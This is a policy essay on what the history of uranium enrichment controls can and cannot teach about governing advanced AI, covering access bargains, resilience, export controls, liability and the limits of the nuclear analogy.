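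Japan's defence minister has urged a debate about acquiring nuclear weapons, citing China. Fuhrmann argued in 2025 that a country can gain some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building a bomb, and returns to the question in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026). Iran's experience casts doubt on that argument, since its enemies attacked it twice in nine months when it was able to build a bomb but had not done so. If other states decide that stopping short of a bomb is the most dangerous position, the restraint that has kept the number of nuclear powers at nine will be harder to maintain.

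### Why assured fuel found few takers

Some governments say they want enrichment only for reactor fuel, and suppliers have tried to remove that reason by guaranteeing the fuel. In 2017 the IAEA opened a reserve in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for about one large reactor. A state with comprehensive safeguards can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for political reasons. By 2025 no country had asked for any of the uranium, and there is no sign that the reserve persuaded any country to abandon an enrichment plant.

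The ordinary fuel market worked well, so most states did not need the reserve. States that did worry about supply wanted independence, which another foreign-controlled source did not give them. Iran invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s and received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Many developing countries also suspected that the offer was a first step towards taking away their right to enrich, because some early proposals asked buyers to give up that right. And guaranteed reactor fuel does not satisfy a government that wants the option of building a bomb.

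Relying on other countries for enrichment has become harder to defend since Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, countries are considering building their own plants to protect against supply shocks. The United States has passed a law to end imports of Russian enriched uranium by 2028, but it still buys more enrichment from Russia than from anyone else.

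A broader bargain has worked at least once. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement that allowed nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it now runs four reactors. It received a nuclear power industry and closer ties with a protector, much more than a promise of emergency fuel. Saudi Arabia has resisted the same terms.

### What restraint could mean for AI

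Sweden could stop pursuing nuclear weapons and keep its reactors, so restraint cost its economy almost nothing. But a country that gave up advanced AI would lose a technology that its companies, hospitals and army want. No alliance or norm is likely to make governments stop wanting it. Governments might still agree to avoid particular uses, or to delay building systems above some level of capability until they know how to control them.

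Agreements on use are easier to reach. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, and neither can check whether the other complies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer model for AI, because it bans weapons while leaving everyone free to do biology. But the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. A norm without inspection can restrain governments that have little wish to break it, but it does not reassure a rival who fears a secret programme.

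A limit on capability would need to address each developer's fear that its rivals will go on if it stops. Latin American countries solved this problem with a regional promise, and leading AI countries would also need some way to see that the others had stopped. Robichaud asks whether norms of caution could emerge around AI systems that improve themselves. He notes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons followed the horrors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI's benefits have so far been easier to see than its worst dangers. Companies also have a motive that governments with nuclear weapons did not, since they may lose customers with every month of restraint. Laws that make developers pay for serious harm would affect that motive more directly than a norm would.

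Restraint works best when the number of capable actors is small. If 22 of 32 capable states decide not to build nuclear weapons, diplomats can concentrate on the other ten. If a million people can run a dangerous model and 99.9% of them would never misuse it, a thousand remain, which is too many for governments to offer each one a security guarantee. Working on motives therefore suits AI capabilities that only states and large companies can afford, but does little about capabilities that have become cheap or that anyone can download.

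### Access to models in return for commitments

A country that can use the best models through a foreign company has less need to train its own, just as a country that can buy reactor fuel has less need to enrich uranium. Leading AI countries could therefore offer access to models and computing power to governments that accept inspections or agree not to train models above some level. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips, and the Emirates promised to bring their security rules into line with American ones. The bargain resembles the 2009 nuclear agreement, in which the Emirates gave up enrichment, but they have not given up training models, and a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trains and openly releases its own.

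The fear of being cut off is greater with AI than with reactor fuel. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load, and its owner can store the next, but a company can end access to a model in seconds. OpenAI blocked users in China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Governments that might face the same treatment have good reason to keep a model of their own. A convincing offer would have to include something the provider can't easily take back, such as a data centre on the customer's soil. But chips under the customer's control are easier to misuse.

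Open-weight models limit what an offer of access is worth. If a country can download a model six or seven months behind the best, the provider is offering little more than that head start and the computing power to serve many users. That may still be attractive, because training a leading model costs more than most countries could justify. A country with reactors can afford to enrich its own fuel, so shared access will probably appeal more to middle-sized countries than assured fuel did. It won't persuade China, which wants to lead, and it gives every customer a chance to distil the model.

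### Spending a head start on defence

A leader that can't stop others from catching up can prepare for the day they do. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover a dangerous ability first, which gives them time to act before it becomes cheap. The nuclear record has almost no example of such preparation. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and intelligence analysts estimated in 1949 that the Soviet Union would most likely need until 1953. Even if the monopoly had lasted until then, nobody could have built a reliable defence for a city. The United States spent its lead mostly on making more bombs, and its proposal for international control of atomic energy failed.

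Many AI dangers are different because people can defend against them. A company can repair the flaw that a model would exploit, and a bank can change its encryption. Preparing a society to withstand such attacks is often called resilience.

But resilience takes time to build. Slow-moving organisations such as hospitals put off repairs, while criminals can adopt new tools without management approval. A lead is useful only if defences are ready before followers catch up, or soon afterwards. Software companies can often repair a serious flaw within weeks, well inside a lag of six or seven months, although many customers take much longer to install the repair. Replacing encryption takes years. Before the discoveries of late 2026, American agencies planned to finish replacing theirs by 2035. Protection against engineered diseases can also take years if it requires new vaccines or better ventilation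 in buildings.

Governments would therefore have to start building the slow defences before any model has the dangerous ability, and use the lead to build the quick ones. They would need developers to test for such abilities early and to give defenders access before the public gets it. Resilience doesn't require an agreement with China, a list of chips or knowledge of who the attacker will be. It also protects against models that were stolen or trained in secret.

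Supply controls and resilience work better together than alone. Even a much wider compute gap might add only about three months to China's lag in AI. That is plenty of time for a software company to fix a flaw and warn its customers, but far too little for a government to build a vaccine factory.

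## Where the comparison between enrichment and AI fails

Researchers were drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2026 several nuclear specialists objected that the comparison was misleading policymakers. Most of their objections are to comparing AI with the bomb, and some are weaker when AI is compared with enrichment.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

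Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language texts that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", then followed up their references. She kept a work only if it was mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorted the works by the problem they address:

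| Problem | Nuclear history used | One lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology's first years | The discovery of fission, wartime secrecy, early plans for international control | A crisis can briefly make radical proposals possible |
| Security and strategy | Deterrence, the Cold War arms race | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The IAEA, arms control treaties | Copying any single institution would be a mistake |
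| Safety at home | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should show beforehand that risks stay below a set limit |

Critics often reject the comparison because the two technologies are so different. Hatz replies that much of its value doesn't depend on close similarity. Theories of deterrence give analysts a vocabulary. For example, "mutual assured destruction" was adapted into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to attack the computing infrastructure those bids would need. Failures such as the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, provide warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. And bold ideas look less eccentric once people know that the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to pursue international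 control.

She is right that people can learn from a failed policy. But her selection rules favour her conclusion, because they exclude works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case, and many sceptics write such works. Someone who has spent months on the history of the IAEA has usually already decided that it is relevant. A government also can't judge from vocabulary and imagination whether a particular control will work. It has to look at the differences one by one, and some of them make a control more useful for AI than it was for enrichment.

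### Anyone with a model can copy it

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls worked because bombs and reactors need enriched uranium or plutonium, which suppliers could withhold. AI has no input that is equally easy to withhold, and companies make money by spreading their models widely. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes an essay that finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

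Encryption software is a closer precedent than enrichment for trying to control a file. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the US government tried and failed to stop the spread of strong encryption with export controls. Software crossed borders easily, and US free speech protections made it doubtful that the government could restrict publication at all. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book because the export rules did not cover books. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any control that depends heavily on restricting software or model weights.

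The AI Frontiers article overstates how scarce the nuclear ingredients were. It calls them "specialized minerals", but any state with natural uranium and working centrifuges can make enriched uranium, so suppliers could withhold it only while centrifuges were hard to get. Nuclear information also leaked, so the real difference is how much work remains after a theft. Pakistan needed years to build working centrifuges from stolen drawings, but someone who copies a model's weights can run the model with almost no further work.

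Copying therefore weakens every measure taken after a transfer. The United States shipped Libya's centrifuge parts to Tennessee, but a government that agreed to delete a model could keep a hidden copy, and no inspector could prove otherwise. This makes it more important to protect weights before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since serving a published model to many users still requires them.

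### AI has no single threshold like the first bomb

Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. AI Frontiers contrasts this with AI, which gains value gradually as its performance improves, as combustion engines did. Panda discusses what this means for inspectors in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can define a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium in advance because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody can define an equivalent quantity of computing power, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods.

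Thinking of AI as a bomb may also distort policy. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that the comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. A government that believes a rival is about to cross a decisive line may feel it has to attack first.

But the AI Frontiers article partly undermines its own point by suggesting that open models slightly behind the best may be good enough for most business uses, crimes and core military tasks. If a model can be good enough for a crime, that crime has a threshold. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers gains little from a better model once his current one can do it. The article also concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage. It seems more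 accurate to say that AI has many thresholds, a different one for each task, and that developers often find out where one lies only after a model has crossed it.

The differences between enrichment and AI weaken inspections and laws that rely on one fixed quantity, such as 25 kg of uranium-235 or 10²⁶ FLOP, but they strengthen export controls between rival states. Delaying a first bomb by eight months achieves little once the eight months are over, whereas an AI rival that stays eight months behind is always at a disadvantage.

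### Private companies lead

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting in Washington where more than 60 specialists in nuclear policy, national security and AI discussed the comparison. The Federation puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, most of it private. Several participants said that calls for a new Manhattan Project hide the most important fact about AI today, which is that the US government isn't the main builder and can't manage the problem through central secrecy. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

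Those figures show who builds AI, but they overstate how widely the leading work has spread, because one company can release several notable models in a year and only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Gibbons worries about this concentration. She compares the American president's power to order a nuclear strike alone with the power of a few chief executives to release models that could eventually harm millions. The parallel is loose, as she recognises, because the harm from a model comes later and through other people's choices. Chief executives also have to deal with boards, courts and regulators. Still, members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and her comparison raises the question of who should be able to stop a model's release.

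In the role of private firms, AI differs less from enrichment than from the bomb. Degussa employed Zippe, FDO employed Khan, and private firms sold parts to Pakistan, Iraq and Libya. Governments that wanted to restrain those firms faced the same problem that governments face with AI companies, because the firms had customers waiting and much of the business was legal.

Agreements that bind only governments and secrecy based on security clearances work less well for AI because private companies lead its development. Alliances are also less useful for restraint, because a promise of military protection doesn't help a company that fears losing customers. But domestic law is more useful because, unlike Khan's customers, a company has an address, assets and employees in a country with courts. Participants at the Washington meeting suggested relying on existing company law and the law on compensation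 for harm. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

Lawmakers wrote nuclear liability law with private companies in mind. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear power station liable for an accident, whoever caused it, and require the operator to carry insurance. In return, they often cap what the operator has to pay, and the state may cover some of the rest. One work in Hatz's review examines these rules as a model for AI disasters. Under similar rules, insurers would have a reason to check an AI developer's precautions, though a cap would weaken that incentive. Insurers also have little experience to help them price a disaster that has never happened.

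Domestic law also applies only within a country's borders. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A government that could be held responsible for a dangerous model would have a reason to supervise the company that built it.

### The same model does civilian and military work

Klyman and Piliero see "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and they say neither process has a peaceful purpose. The United States bases its nuclear cooperation with nearly 50 countries on this distinction. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

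The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich answers this argument in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research centre in Aachen. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. Governments drew that line in long political, legal and technical negotiations; it did not follow from the technology. They adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

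The history of enrichment supports her. The 20% mark for highly enriched uranium is a convention, and diplomats negotiated the 3.67% limit in Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement. Even the processes that Klyman and Piliero call purely military have civilian uses. France reprocesses spent fuel from its nuclear power stations, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

Her reply is incomplete, because a negotiated limit is useful only if somebody can tell when a country has exceeded it. Inspectors could check Iran's agreed enrichment limit of 3.67% by taking a sample and measuring it. Governments could agree to ban the release of models that can help design a pathogen, but testing a model for that ability is much less certain. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A model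 that fails a test may succeed when someone rephrases the request or trains it a little further.

No measurable line separates peaceful AI models from military ones, which weakens lists of dual-use goods and buyers' promises about peaceful use. A customer who has kept such a promise for months can break it in an afternoon without changing any equipment. Agreements about conduct become more attractive, because they don't require anyone to tell the two kinds of model apart. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. Klyman and Piliero point out that the agreement restricts ships' conduct rather than their characteristics, so it stayed useful as navies changed. They suggest adapting its requirement to announce dangerous manoeuvres into a requirement to announce large training runs in advance.

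They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets through hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. An agreement on conduct may survive changes in technology, but it still depends on each side being able to notice and respond to a breach.

### Old centrifuges still work, but models soon fall behind

The design that Khan first copied gave Pakistan a bomb even though Urenco had already abandoned it. The most capable AI model is usually surpassed within months. Several works in Hatz's review express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could keep pace with AI development. Röhrlich notes that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the IAEA, the first international nuclear authority.

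The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and a similar delay would make an AI agency's first rules useless. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for 12 years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3¹², or about 530,000. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 2 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 chip could perform in less than a week. The trend would probably slow before then, but even a much smaller fall would let developers reach that capability in facilities the agency wasn't monitoring.

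Methods last longer than models, though. Most leading language models still use versions of the Transformer, which dates from 2017. An outdated model also keeps its abilities, but whether they remain dangerous depends on what defenders have done since. A program that exploits a software flaw doesn't work on computers whose owners have fixed the flaw, while instructions for making a poison still work after ten years. In this respect, a model that can give such instructions is more like a stock of highly enriched uranium than a computer virus.

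Rapid change in AI weakens any list or threshold that officials can't revise quickly, but it makes secrecy and chip controls more effective, because stolen models and old chips don't stay competitive for long.

### AI can speed up AI research

Unlike centrifuges, AI can help design better versions of itself. The British statistician I.J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, the company's main model, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Leading developers have since given AI much more of their research to do.

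The effect of AI assistance on followers depends on who gets it. In the earlier example of a tenfold gap in compute, with compute tripling and efficiency growing tenfold each year, the lag was about eight months. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research for everyone, each year would bring two years' worth of efficiency gains, a hundredfold increase, and the lag would shrink to about five months.

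Now suppose that only the leader gets this help and keeps the results private. Its advantage in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows by some factor r each year, so after t years the follower's lag is:

lag in years = ln(K × rᵗ) / ln(g × s)

The follower's lag depends on the initial gap, the yearly growth in the follower's efficiency and compute, and how much faster the leader's efficiency grows. If efficiency grows a hundredfold a year for the leader and tenfold for the follower, a ratio of 10, the lag rises from eight months to 16 after one year and 24 after two. The same technology could therefore bring followers closer or leave them far behind.

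Ord, one of the authors in Hatz's review, gives a reason to doubt that a leader could keep such gains to itself. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and he expects that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind. Followers can also use open-weight models in their own research. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with ten times as many chips can run far more of them, even if everyone has the same model. Followers will probably get some of the benefit, but less than whoever has the most compute.

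This makes chip controls more valuable, because chips would run AI systems that do research as well as train models, but it weakens compute thresholds and inspections. If efficiency grew a hundredfold in a year, a capability that needs a 45-megawatt site today would need 450 kilowatts a year later, and inspectors would have almost no time to adapt.

Daley assumes that the United States and China would accept monitoring because neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large lead did become permanent, the leading country would have no reason to let its rival see what it was doing. Some Cold War agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and a race that might end in monopoly would not give the two countries that reason for restraint. Daley therefore describes the analogy as "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn from arms control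 how to verify an agreement, but the history doesn't show that the leading AI countries would want one.

### What one history can prove

Each of these arguments uses the same few decades of nuclear history. Hatz cites Ord's warning that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early plans for international control and note that their sample is a single case and that the surviving record may be biased. For example, historians can't determine from documents whether Iran needed Khan's help, and they can't compare his network with one that nobody discovered.

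Adding other technologies to the comparison is of limited help. Vermeer compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asks whether each posed serious risks, had both civilian and military uses, had high barriers to entry, and depended on physical things that governments could control. Nuclear technology had all four. Encryption had low barriers to entry and no physical component that governments could control, and the controls on it failed. But four technologies are too few to show which of those two differences mattered. The answer would matter in practice for AI, because barriers to entry are now high at the frontier but low a few months behind it.

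The nuclear system's best-known success also proves less than it appears to. Vermeer counts the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 among its unequivocal successes. Suppose that the chance of an attack had been the same every year, p, and independent from one year to the next. The probability of 81 peaceful years would be:

(1 − p)⁸¹

If the yearly risk of an attack were about 3.6%, a peaceful record this long would still have about a 5% chance of occurring, so the record can't rule out that risk at the usual 95% standard. A risk that high would make an attack more likely than not within the next 20 years. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't tell from the record alone.

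The nuclear record is also unfinished. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. An assessment written in 2010, when the two countries signed the treaty, would have been more hopeful than one written now. Panda writes in his paper for the Washington meeting that specialists still disagree about basic lessons of the nuclear age, including how deterrence works and what proliferation leads to.

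A single case can disprove a general claim much more easily than it can establish one. Fifteen people at Union Carbide disproved the belief that centrifuges were beyond a small team, and Iraq alone showed that inspecting declared sites could miss a weapons programme. But there have been too few known attempts to cheat under the Additional Protocol to establish that it is reliable.
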